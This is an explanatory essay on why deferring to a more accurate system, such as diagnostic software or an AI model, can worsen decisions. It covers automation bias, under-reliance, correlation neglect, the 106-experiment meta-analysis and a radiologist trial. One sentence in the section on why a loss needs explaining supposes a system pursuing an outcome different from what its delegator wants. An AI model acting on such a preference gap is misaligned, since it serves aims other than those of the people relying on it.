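# When delegating decisions to a more capable system lowers the quality of outcomes

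## How deferring to a better reasoner can make outcomes worse

Delegating a decision means letting another reasoner's answer settle it. People delegate to colleagues and specialists, and now also to machines such as statistical formulas, diagnostic software, chess engines and large language models. Following a machine that is more accurate than the person usually improves the outcome, but sometimes makes it worse. Researchers in psychology, economics, medicine and computer science have proposed several explanations, and a fix for one problem, such as trusting the system less, can make another worse.

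*When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (The World, 2016) recounts a well-known case at a San Francisco hospital. Brooke Levitt, a nurse ten months into the job, had an order to give 39 antibiotic pills to a 16-year-old, Pablo Garcia. The dose seemed like a lot to her. She thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, but scanned the barcode on the first pill instead. The computer confirmed that 39 was the intended dose, so she gave him all of them. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, though he survived. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, someone had typed one wrong number into a single field. Each time the software flagged the excessive dose, a person chose to keep it.

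Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, who wrote a book prompted by the case, blamed deference to technology, saying "we've gotten so used to it being righter than we are". That habit has a sound basis, and Wachter himself thinks these systems make care safer on the whole and would not go to a hospital without them. But the scan could only confirm that the pills matched the order, and Levitt's doubt was about the order itself. She dropped her suspicion, which was the only new evidence at the bedside.

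A single case in which deferring to a system led to a worse outcome cannot show that the system does harm overall. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial of an AI for reading lung tissue, in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with the AI's help. They corrected 477 diagnoses that they had got wrong unaided, and gave up 12 correct ones after seeing a wrong prediction. Someone who looked only at those 12 cases could wrongly conclude that the AI made the pathologists less accurate.

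### Who decides, and compared with what

Delegation can be formal, as when a bank lets a model approve loans, or habitual, as when a person officially decides but accepts whatever the system recommends. Levitt delegated by habit. Advice in the strict sense leaves the judgment with the person, who weighs the system's answer along with everything else. In review, the system decides, and its answer stands unless a person overrides it. Review is easy to overrate. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed that an AI had given it.

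Whether any of these arrangements works depends on what it is compared with. One baseline is the human deciding without the system. Another is the system's answers carried out unchanged. Joint performance is the quality of the decisions the human and the system make together. Researchers call the result complementarity if joint performance beats both baselines, and impairment if it falls below the human baseline.

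Outcomes can also be compared with the best attainable combination of human and system. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines this benchmark as the expected score of a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the case and both parties' answers, then picks one of those answers. The paper compares this with the score from always using the better of the two parties. The difference is the most that this kind of collaboration can add, and it may be zero.

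Suppose a person and a system answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and the person gets 70 right and the system 90. They agree on 70 questions, of which 65 are right and 5 wrong. On the 30 where they disagree, the system is right 25 times and the person 5 times. Someone who could identify those 5 would score 95 by following the person on them and the system on the rest. Someone who had no way to identify them could do no better than follow the system every time, which would score 90 with no contribution from the person.

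The outcome therefore depends on whether there are clues to when the system is wrong. The person may have seen something the system can't access. The system may also report its confidence in each answer, which helps if that confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given at 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. A routing rule can then send the doubtful cases to the person and leave the rest to the system.

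Two pieces of evidence that are each too weak to justify a decision can be strong enough together. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of true cases and each raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. An alarm from either one, taken alone, means only a 6.5% chance of disease, which is too low to justify treatment. If both raise the alarm and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%, which is high enough.

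### Why a loss needs explaining

Free advice should never make an ideal reasoner's decisions worse on average. Suppose a doctor must either treat a patient or wait, and the chance of disease is 40%. Without advice, the doctor should wait, and will be right 60% of the time. If a system offers a free opinion that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the patient is ill, the doctor can follow it and be right 80% of the time. If the system were right only 55% of the time, the patient would more likely be healthy than ill even after a positive answer. The doctor should then ignore the opinion and wait, and would still be right 60% of the time.

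The option of ignoring advice protects the ideal reasoner. The statistician I. J. Good gave a short general proof in 1967, which the philosopher Schwarz sets out in a few lines. A reasoner who chooses before hearing the adviser must pick the one act that is best on average over all the possible answers, while a reasoner who waits can pick the best act for each answer. The average result of waiting can therefore never be lower. David Blackwell had proved a broader result in the early 1950s. If one source of information is a blurred version of another, an ideal reasoner expects to do at least as well with the sharper source, whatever the decision.

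Both results hold only in expectation, so good advice can still mislead in a particular case. They also require that the reasoner use the information correctly and that the information be free. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes the standard view that the supposed exceptions all involve a hidden cost of learning. The guarantee covers only advice that a person can ignore, and someone who has handed over the decision, or who accepts every recommendation unexamined, no longer has that option.

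If outcomes get worse, one of the conditions has failed, usually in one of four ways. People may give the system's information too much or too little weight. They may put in less effort because the system is there, and so lose knowledge they would otherwise have brought. The system may pursue a somewhat different outcome from the one the delegator wants (a preference gap), so an answer that is excellent by the system's standard can be poor by the delegator's. Or many people may consult the same system and lose their independence, so that their errors no longer cancel out.

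Amin and colleagues show that, under common measures of error such as squared error, the gain from an AI's advice equals the value a perfect user would get from it beyond what the person already knows, minus a penalty for misusing it. The penalty measures how far the person's decisions are from a perfect user's. The value of the advice to a perfect user is never negative, and the advice does harm exactly when the penalty exceeds that value.

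Deferring to a more capable system can worsen decisions through correlation neglect, which means treating two judgments as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. A radiologist who sees a shadow on an X-ray and then learns that the AI flagged the same shadow may feel twice as sure, even though the flag adds little new evidence. The risk grows with information overlap, the share of the system's evidence that the person already has. This analysis treats the person's own knowledge as fixed, so it leaves out doctors who stop looking closely at X-rays because they expect the AI to do so.

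### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"The human and the AI did worse together" can mean several things, and they call for different responses.

*Joint performance is below the system alone.* Return to the 100 questions, and suppose that the person follows the system in 18 of the 30 disagreements, chosen more or less blindly. On average the disagreements come out like this:

| | System right | System wrong |
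|---|---|---|
| Person follows the system | 15 | 3 |
| Person overrides the system | 10 | 2 |

The joint score is 82, which is above the person's 70 but below the system's 90. It consists of the 65 answers that both had right, 15 where the person accepted the system's correct answer, and 2 where the person rejected its wrong one. The main problem is the 10 correct answers that the person rejected, so the remedy is to defer more. But an observer who looked only at the 3 wrong answers the person accepted would conclude that the person trusts the system too much. Guo and colleagues find this contradiction in published work. They trace it to a common definition of appropriate reliance, accepting the system's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which nobody can do without already knowing the answers.

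In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, and the formulas generally did at least as well. Yet people often give an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, especially after seeing it make a mistake, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found under-reliance on AI more common than over-reliance. Still, a person who scores below the system has not necessarily deferred too rarely. She may have overridden it about as often as she should have, but in the wrong cases.

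*Joint performance is below the unaided human.* This is impairment, and it is a much stronger claim. In the example, a person who follows the system blindly in some fraction of the disagreements will score somewhere between 70 and 90 on average, whatever the fraction. To fall below 70 she must follow the system mostly where it is wrong, or get worse at the questions that she used to answer correctly. (With estimates on a scale, double-counting shared evidence can do it too.)

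Some authors conflate the claim that human-AI teams do worse than the better of the two parties with the claim that they do worse than the human alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) states that these teams "frequently underperform either party acting alone", which is easy to read as meaning that AI makes people perform worse. It cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the meta-analysis found that the teams did worse on average than the better of the two parties, but better than the human alone.

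A comparison restricted to the system's mistakes can mislead in the same way. On cases that the AI got wrong, clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) diagnosed 63% correctly alone and 53% with the AI's help. The drop is evidence of automation bias, which means following a system's wrong advice or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. But a hospital can't decide from that drop alone whether to switch the system off. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues found that AI assistance improved the overall accuracy of 28 pathology experts, even though a wrong prediction overturned a previously correct judgment in about 7% of AI-assisted estimates.

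A better system can give worse joint performance than a weaker one if its user checks it less carefully. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and its user, knowing it is unreliable, checks every answer and corrects 15 of the 20 errors. The joint score is 95. An upgraded system answers 90 correctly, but the user checks less carefully and corrects only 2 of the 10 errors, so the joint score falls to 92. Reduced checking of a system that has usually been right is called automation complacency. Both scores may still be far above what the user could manage alone, so the upgraded system need not be worse than no system. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a higher-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

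Even a user who reasons perfectly can do better with a less accurate system. An upgrade may mainly improve how a system uses evidence that the user already has, while a less accurate rival uses evidence that is new to her. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, because the less accurate system is not necessarily a noisier version of the more accurate one. A buyer who compares systems by how they score when tested alone can therefore choose the wrong one.

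*A group can get worse even when each member improves.* Five people vote on yes-or-no questions, and each is right 70% of the time, with independent errors. The majority is right about 84% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least three voters are wrong on the same question. If all five start copying a system that is right 80% of the time, each voter's record improves, but they are now all wrong on the same questions, so the majority is right only 80% of the time.

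## Measuring whether delegation helped or hurt

An organisation that wants to know whether a system has improved its decisions can run a trial, but it has to define success first. A bank might measure whether borrowers repay within two years, and a radiology department might measure whether a later biopsy finds cancer. Managers who choose the measure after seeing the results can usually find one that makes the new system look good.

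Evaluators also have to say how harmful each kind of error is. Missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary biopsy, so two arrangements with the same number of errors can do very different amounts of harm. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) sets the harm of a miss at 1, expresses the harm of a false alarm relative to it, and works out for which values the system's advice improves decisions. This helps when people disagree about how harmful the errors are, because the answer may be the same for every value any of them would accept.

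### Three arms on the same cases

The trial needs an arm for each baseline (people alone and the system alone) and a third in which people decide with the system's help, as they would at work. All three arms should use the same cases or randomly assigned ones, since otherwise one arm may get easier cases. The system-only arm is often easy to run, because researchers can record the system's answers and mark them later without anyone acting on them.

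The human-only arm can use a separate group of people, or the same people can answer each case before and after they see the system's answer. Asking the same people twice shows which answers the advice changed. But someone who has already committed to an answer may treat advice differently from someone who sees it before answering, so the trial should follow the order the workplace will use.

Some decisions make it impossible to observe what would have happened under the alternative. A judge who demands cash bail, for example, never learns how the arrested person would have behaved if released without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues got around this problem with an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge saw a recommendation based on a risk score in a random subset of bail hearings. A formula computed the score from the person's age and criminal history.

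Suppose each arm of such a trial has 1,000 people. The judge releases 600 people who then behave well in the arm with the advice, and 580 in the arm without it. Random assignment makes the number who would behave well if released about the same in both arms. The advice must therefore have spared about 20 such people from needless bail, even though nobody knows how many others still faced it. Researchers can directly count the people who were released and then offended, so they can calculate the difference between the two arms' error rates without knowing either rate.

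In the real trial, the judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and about 25% when the judge had, and the error rate stayed about the same. The formula never decided cases alone, so the trial could only give a range for how it would have done. That range was still narrow enough to show that the formula would have made more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. It tended to recommend bail for people who would have behaved well.

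### Counting overrides

The three scores show whether combining the person and the system helped or hurt, and a count of overrides shows where the gains and losses occurred. Suppose a system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. A person reviews its answers and overrides 60. Twenty overrides correct a wrong answer and 40 replace a right answer with a wrong one, so the joint score is 900 + 20 − 40 = 880.

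This reviewer has some skill. The system is wrong on 10% of cases, so someone who overrode 60 answers at random would repair about 6. She repaired 20, which means that she can partly tell when the system is wrong, and she still lowered the score. If she makes *r* repairs and *b* breaks, the joint score is 900 + *r* − *b*, which exceeds 900 only if *r* is greater than *b*. Her overrides help only if more than half of them are right. The better the system, the harder this gets, because there are fewer errors to find among more correct answers. (If there are more than two possible answers, an override can also swap one wrong answer for another, which changes nothing.)

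*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a general version of this rule, assuming that the person never rejects an answer she and the system both gave. If the system is stronger, the pair does better than either alone exactly when more than half of the person's overrides are right. If the person is stronger, this happens exactly when more than half of her switches to the system's answer are right.

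They also counted answers in seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The table shows two of these studies alongside the worked example. An override here includes any case where the clinician kept a first answer that the AI contradicted.

| | Unaided human | System alone | Repairs | Breaks | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | not measured | 90% | 20 | 40 | 88% |
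| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 203 | 249 | 77% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 55 | 25 | 88% |

Four of the seven studies, including the knee scans, showed no complementarity, and in all four the AI was the stronger party. Campagner and colleagues' own counts suggest that clinicians went wrong mainly by rejecting good advice, rather than through the "dominance trap" they propose, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. When the radiologists were right about a knee and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 202 times out of 223. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they switched only 46 times out of 284. In the other three studies, too, clinicians rejected correct answers far more often than they accepted wrong ones.

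The threshold of one half applies only when all errors are equally harmful. If a missed disease does harm *M* and a false alarm does harm *F*, then when the doctor overrides the system's verdict that a patient is healthy, a right override prevents *M* and a wrong one causes *F*. If a share *p* of such overrides are right, they are worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means *p* must be greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, more than one in ten of these overrides must be right, compared with more than nine in ten when the doctor cancels the system's alarms.

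The 60 overrides in the example could therefore have helped or hurt a lot. If they all changed "healthy" to "ill", they prevented 20 misses and caused 40 false alarms, a net benefit equal to preventing 140 false alarms. If they all changed "ill" to "healthy", they prevented 20 false alarms and caused 40 misses, a net harm equal to causing 340 false alarms. A trial should count overrides in each direction separately.

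A trial with few overrides gives little evidence about whether they help. If each of a person's overrides had a 50% chance of being right, 20 or fewer out of 60 would be right in less than 1% of trials, while 3 or fewer out of 10 would be right in about one trial in six.

Rare but serious errors are even harder to measure. If an error occurs on average once in 1,000 cases, a trial of 1,000 cases has a more than one-in-three chance of containing none. According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a referee made a related objection to an early draft of a meta-analysis of human-AI experiments, arguing that people supervise accurate systems mainly to catch rare failures, which average performance does not capture. The authors accepted the point and recommended measures that weight errors by how serious they are. An organisation that keeps reviewers to catch rare failures can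 test them by adding known examples to their caseload.

### What 106 experiments found

That meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported scores for humans alone, AI alone and the two together. The search returned 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments and 370 results, or effect sizes.

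The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary from person to person), with a correction for small samples. If unaided people average 70% on a test, people with AI help average 76.4%, and the standard deviation is 10 points, *g* is about +0.64. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The same *g* represents a larger difference in percentage points when people's scores vary more widely.

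| | Effect sizes | Joint vs better party | Joint vs unaided human |
|---|---|---|---|
| All results | 370 | −0.23 | +0.64 |
| Human stronger | 121 | +0.46 | +0.40 |
| AI stronger | 249 | −0.54 | +0.74 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | +0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | +0.52 |

(When the human is stronger, the last two columns make the same comparison. The small gap between them comes from the statistical model, and when the authors analysed those results separately, both figures were +0.39.)

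The average loss against the better party had a 95% confidence interval of −0.39 to −0.07, and the average gain over the unaided human had one of 0.53 to 0.74. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because researchers appear to publish results more readily when people with AI help outperform those without it. There was no sign of this bias in the comparison with the better party.

The human-AI combination can do worse than the better party without doing worse than the AI, because the human was the better party in about a third of the results. Compared with the AI alone, the combination averaged +0.30, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62. According to the press release, MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the teams "didn't surpass the capabilities of AI systems operating on their own". That describes the cases where the AI was stronger better than it describes the whole set.

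The most useful result for someone deciding whether to delegate is the difference between experiments where the AI was stronger and those where the human was. A person who blindly follows the system in some fraction of cases will on average do worse than the better of the two would alone. The experiments with stronger AIs fit that pattern. Those with stronger humans instead showed a gain of +0.46, which means these people could often tell when the weaker system was right.

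Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust advice about it. They illustrate this with two tasks from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), which used the same interface and the same kind of participants. The AI alone scored 73% on both tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

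The AI was a mock-up that researchers told participants was 90% accurate. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases but only 3 of 10 difficult ones, such as similar-looking woodpeckers. The joint scores of 69% and 90% appear to come from a group that also saw warnings on the difficult cases, such as a note that the model was only 20% accurate on that type. Bird-watchers who saw the AI's answer without a warning did worse on the woodpeckers than people with no AI, but those who saw the warning did not.

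The warnings should have been even more useful for the hotel reviews. With only two possible answers, anyone told that the AI is right 20% of the time can reverse its answer and be right 80% of the time. A participant who did this on the difficult reviews and followed the AI on the rest would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%. But participants did no better on the difficult reviews with the warning than without it.

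In a third task in the same study, classifying satellite images, people alone scored about 90%, far above the AI, but its help made no significant difference to their overall accuracy. People who outperform a system therefore don't always gain from consulting it.

The split by task type is less certain. Decision tasks asked people to choose among options or estimate a number, while creation tasks asked for open-ended work such as text or images. The gain of +0.19 on creation tasks is based on 34 results and could be zero, though the difference between the two types was statistically significant. The paper suggests that creative work includes routine parts that a person can leave to the AI, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

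### How far the averages apply

None of these averages shows that deferring to AI caused harm. Where the AI was stronger, people who accepted all its answers would have matched its score and avoided the loss of 0.54. That loss arose because people overrode the AI's correct answers more often than they corrected its wrong ones. If deferring had caused harm, the joint score would have fallen below the unaided human's, but on average it was well above.

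In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The experiments therefore mostly tested advice, and they provide little evidence about arrangements in which the AI decides or a rule divides cases between the human and the AI. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the human and the AI in advance.

The results also varied widely. Chance differences between samples explain only about 2% of the variation, and most of the rest remains unexplained. The estimated spread implies a standard deviation of about 1.1 between settings, nearly five times the average loss. In decision tasks scored on accuracy, the person and the system together did better than either alone in 140 of 315 results. The average of −0.23 is therefore a weak guide to what will happen in any one hospital or bank.

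Most of the experiments also predate the widespread use of large language models, and many used simple classifiers, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out. The combination's loss against the better party shrank from −0.56 in 2020 and −0.47 in 2021 to roughly zero in 2022 and 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes no overall effect in either direction in the later years. Over the same period, the combination's score relative to the AI alone rose from about −0.2 to about +0.7, while its lead over the unaided human changed much less. This suggests that the loss shrank because the later experiments paired people with relatively weaker systems, not because people had learned to work with AI.

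Newer evidence does not support the improvement. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. As of October 26, 2026, they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI help did better than unaided people, with an effect size of 0.53. They did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 when the analysis excluded outlying experiments.

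That second comparison uses only 171 effect sizes because the other experiments did not report how the AI performed alone. More than 90% of the results cannot show whether the human improved on the system. The automated method could also introduce errors. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a second AI's decisions matched 90% of those made at the first screening and 83% at full-text review. The results also lag behind the newest models because the researchers accept only peer-reviewed work.

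The main reply to the 2024 meta-analysis is *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), which re-examined the same 74 papers and found that people rarely had a chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical experiment was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 gave such feedback.

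The average result against the better party was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers, with a clear loss of 0.31 without feedback and a gain of 0.30 with it. That gain was uncertain and based on only 24 effect sizes. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so those that gave it may have differed in other ways.

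A short trial without feedback may underestimate how well people could do with a system once they know its weaknesses. It could also overestimate how well they would do, because practice can make people less watchful. An organisation can check for both effects by telling people the right answer after each case, where it is available, and comparing how often they override the system in the first weeks of the trial with how often they do so in later months.

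## Finding out what the human knows that the system does not

People who lower a system's score in a trial by overriding it may still have useful evidence that they combine badly with the system's answer. If so, an organisation that stops consulting them would lose that evidence, when it could instead improve how they combine the two. To tell whether people lack useful evidence or combine it badly, an organisation needs to know how far their evidence overlaps with the system's. Amin and colleagues built a mathematical model of this.

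### What advice is worth to someone who already knows something

One example is an appraiser who estimates what houses will sell for and can consult pricing software. Her loss on each house is the square of the difference between her estimate and the sale price. In the model, the value of a source of information is how much it lowers the average loss of someone who uses it perfectly, compared with someone who knows nothing about the particular house.

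The software's marginal value is how much it lowers the loss of a perfect user who already knows what the appraiser knows. If the software relies on sales records that the appraiser has already read, its marginal value can be close to zero even though it is accurate.

Marginal value can also be larger than the value of the system alone. In the earlier example of a rare disease, neither alarm justified treatment by itself, but the two together did.

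The earlier rule for when advice helps can now be written in these terms:

gain from assistance = marginal value of the system's information − penalty for misuse

The equation holds for any measure of loss if the penalty is defined as the extra loss from combining the information imperfectly. For squared error, Amin and colleagues prove that the penalty equals the average squared gap between the person's decisions and a perfect user's. One large misjudgment therefore adds more to the penalty than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

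An organisation can run the same calculation in reverse to estimate how much a perfect user who already has the system's information would gain from the person's. If the gain is close to zero, accuracy is little reason to keep the person involved.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In the model, the quality of evidence is its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. The precisions of independent sources add, so the best combination of two sources with precisions of 4 and 5 has a precision of 9 and an average squared error of 1/9.

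Each side's evidence consists of equally informative facts with independent errors. The overlap coefficient, *L*, is the share of the system's facts that the person already has. Suppose the appraiser has 8 facts about a house and the software has 10, and they share 7. Then *L* = 7/10 = 0.7. If each fact has a precision of 0.5, her evidence has precision *tH* = 4 and the software's has *tA* = 5. Both also start from general knowledge of house prices, with precision *t0* = 20.

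An appraiser who neglects the correlation treats the software's estimate as if it rested on 10 new facts. She thinks her total precision is *T* = *t0* + *tH* + *tA* = 29, and she weights each of the three sources by its share of that total, so the software gets a weight of 5/29.

Her actual loss follows in three steps.

1. Each source contributes its squared weight times its variance. For a source with precision *t*, this is (*t*/*T*)² × 1/*t*, or *t*/*T*². The three contributions add up to *T*/*T*², which is 1/*T*. This would be her whole loss if the sources were independent.
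2. Her errors and the software's tend to go the same way because they share 7 facts. Each fact has a variance of 2 and counts for 1/8 of her evidence and 1/10 of the software's. The covariance, which measures how far the two errors move together, is therefore 7 × 2 × 1/8 × 1/10 = 0.175. In general it is *L*/*tH*.
3. This adds a term equal to twice the product of the two weights and the covariance: 2 × (*tH*/*T*) × (*tA*/*T*) × (*L*/*tH*), which simplifies to 2·*L*·*tA*/*T*².

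Her average loss is therefore

1/*T* + 2·*L*·*tA*/*T*²

Without the software it would be 1/(*t0* + *tH*). To find when the software makes her worse, write *S* for *t0* + *tH*, so that *T* = *S* + *tA*. Impairment means that 1/*T* + 2·*L*·*tA*/*T*² is greater than 1/*S*. Multiplying both sides by *S*·*T*² and cancelling leaves 2·*L*·*S*·*tA* − *S*·*tA* > *tA*². Dividing by *tA* gives the condition

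*tA* < (2*L* − 1)(*t0* + *tH*)

If less than half of the system's evidence is shared, the right-hand side is negative and the system can't make her less accurate on average. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.4 × 24 = 9.6, which is above the software's precision of 5, so the software does make her less accurate. The table gives the losses, with prices in millions of dollars. The typical error is the square root of the loss.

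| Who decides | Average loss | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Appraiser alone | 0.0417 | $204,000 |
| Appraiser with software, ignoring the overlap | 0.0428 | $207,000 |
| Software alone | 0.0400 | $200,000 |
| Ideal combination | 0.0397 | $199,000 |

The software is more precise than the appraiser, but its advice makes her estimates less accurate. Used correctly, the advice would reduce her loss by 0.0019, but misusing it adds 0.0031. She also becomes overconfident, expecting a loss of 1/29, or 0.0345, which is lower than her actual loss. The differences are small here because general knowledge of prices provides most of the precision.

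The harm here comes from blending the two estimates. If the appraiser had adopted the software's answer, her loss would have been 0.0400, which is less than her loss when she works alone. Even perfectly combining her own evidence with the software's answer would lower that loss by only 0.0003.

The form of the advice also matters. The ideal user in the table sees only the software's final estimate and can't fully separate the three facts that are new to her from the seven she already had. If the software listed its facts, an ideal user could pool all 11 and reach a loss of 1/25.5, or 0.0392. A list would also make it easier for a real appraiser to see which facts she had already counted.

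### What happens as systems improve

Using the model, Amin and colleagues find three patterns in who should decide as a system becomes more precise, if the person keeps ignoring the overlap. The table gives the thresholds for the overlap values they plot, with *t0* and *tH* both equal to 1.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with system is best | System alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (low) | never | *tA* below 1.55 | *tA* above 1.55 |
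| 0.67 (intermediate) | *tA* below 0.68 | *tA* from 0.68 to 1.10 | *tA* above 1.10 |
| 0.85 (high) | *tA* below 1 | never | *tA* above 1 |

When the system's information overlaps little with the person's, even a weak system's advice helps, because most of it is new. With intermediate overlap, advice from a weak system does harm, advice from a better one helps, and an even better one should decide alone. With high overlap, the person should decide without advice until the system is more precise than they are, and the system should decide alone after that.

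Overlap is intermediate when it is between 1/2 and 1/2 + *tH*/(2(*t0* + *tH*)). The upper limit is 0.75 in the table but only 0.58 for the appraiser, so her overlap of 0.7 is high. She should work without the software if its precision is below 4 and let it decide if its precision is above 4.

In all three patterns the system eventually does better alone than with the person's help. This result depends on the person's mistake, since a perfect user could never lower the system's score, and on the system being able to keep gathering evidence. If the appraiser can smell damp in the cellar and notice traffic noise, while the software has only sales records, the software may run out of records before it reaches the threshold.

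### How 227 radiologists used an AI's advice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) looked for these mistakes in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients and stated the probability of various abnormalities. Each radiologist read some X-rays with neither the patient's clinical history nor an AI's probability for each abnormality, some with one and some with both. The AI had learned from about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image, so only the radiologists had the evidence in the history.

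Most of the radiologists read each patient once. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget the AI's earlier answers. Another 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The repeated readings showed how the AI changed each radiologist's judgment of the same X-ray.

Five experienced chest specialists also read every case. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers counted an abnormality as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. The results therefore measure agreement with experts, who can be wrong.

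The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's probability and a radiologist's unaided one would have been more accurate than 86% of them, so the radiologists had something to add. Yet seeing the AI's probabilities did not improve their accuracy on average, even though they took those probabilities into account, moving their answers 18% closer to the AI's, and spent about 4% longer with the AI than without it. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

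Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The AI's advice helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and hurt when its estimated probability was intermediate. The advice also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. Radiologists who used the advice perfectly would not have lost accuracy when the AI was uncertain.

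The researchers then estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. They used log-odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up. A perfect user would give a weight of 1 both to her own judgment and to whatever the AI's answer added to it. The radiologists gave their own judgment a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence only 0.26. In the model that best fitted their answers, they also made no allowance for evidence that they and the AI shared.

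These two mistakes can occur together. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30%, and the AI also gives 30%, based on the same shadow. If the AI has picked up nothing that she missed, she should stay at 30%. But 30% is three times the usual rate, so if she treats the AI's answer as independent evidence and gives it full weight, her estimate rises to 62%. With the weights from the experiment, she gives the AI's evidence only about a quarter of full weight, but her estimate still rises too far, to about 40%.

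According to Agarwal and colleagues' analysis, underweighting the AI's advice would do no harm by itself, because someone who discounts good advice still moves part of the way in the right direction. Someone who ignores the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's can move in the wrong direction. For example, if the AI usually gives 50% for shadows like the one on a scan, then 30% is a reason to worry less, but a radiologist who compares it with the usual rate of 10% will worry more.

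The researchers sorted the readings by where the AI's answer would lead someone who ignored the overlap. The table shows how the AI changed the gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the specialists' verdict. A minus sign means accuracy improved.

| Ignoring the overlap would move the estimate | Share of readings | Radiologists | Perfect user |
|---|---|---|---|
| in the right direction and not too far | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
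| in the right direction but more than it should | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| in the wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The radiologists improved only in the first group. The fitted model correctly predicts whether accuracy rises or falls in each group, but it underestimates all three effects.

Another experiment casts some doubt on the explanation. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21, before and after seeing an AI's verdict. People who were already more than about 62% sure that the person was over 21 barely changed their estimate, on average, when the AI agreed. Someone who double-counted the evidence in the photograph would have become surer. Two other rules for how people revise beliefs also predicted the answers better than the kind of rule fitted to the radiologists. But these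 participants saw only "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", so they may have reasoned differently from radiologists who saw a probability.

Results also varied among the radiologists, 48% of whom did improve with the AI. Martin (2026) reanalysed the data in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* and found that, among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from the AI.

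Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, given how the radiologists used the AI's advice, either the AI or the radiologist should decide most cases alone. If the radiologists had combined the evidence perfectly, it would have been best for them to decide many more cases with the AI's help.

### Estimating the overlap

An organisation can estimate overlap from past cases if it knows, for each one, the right answer, the system's answer and the answer the person gave without the system. It should collect the unaided answers before people get used to the system, or have them work without it for a while.

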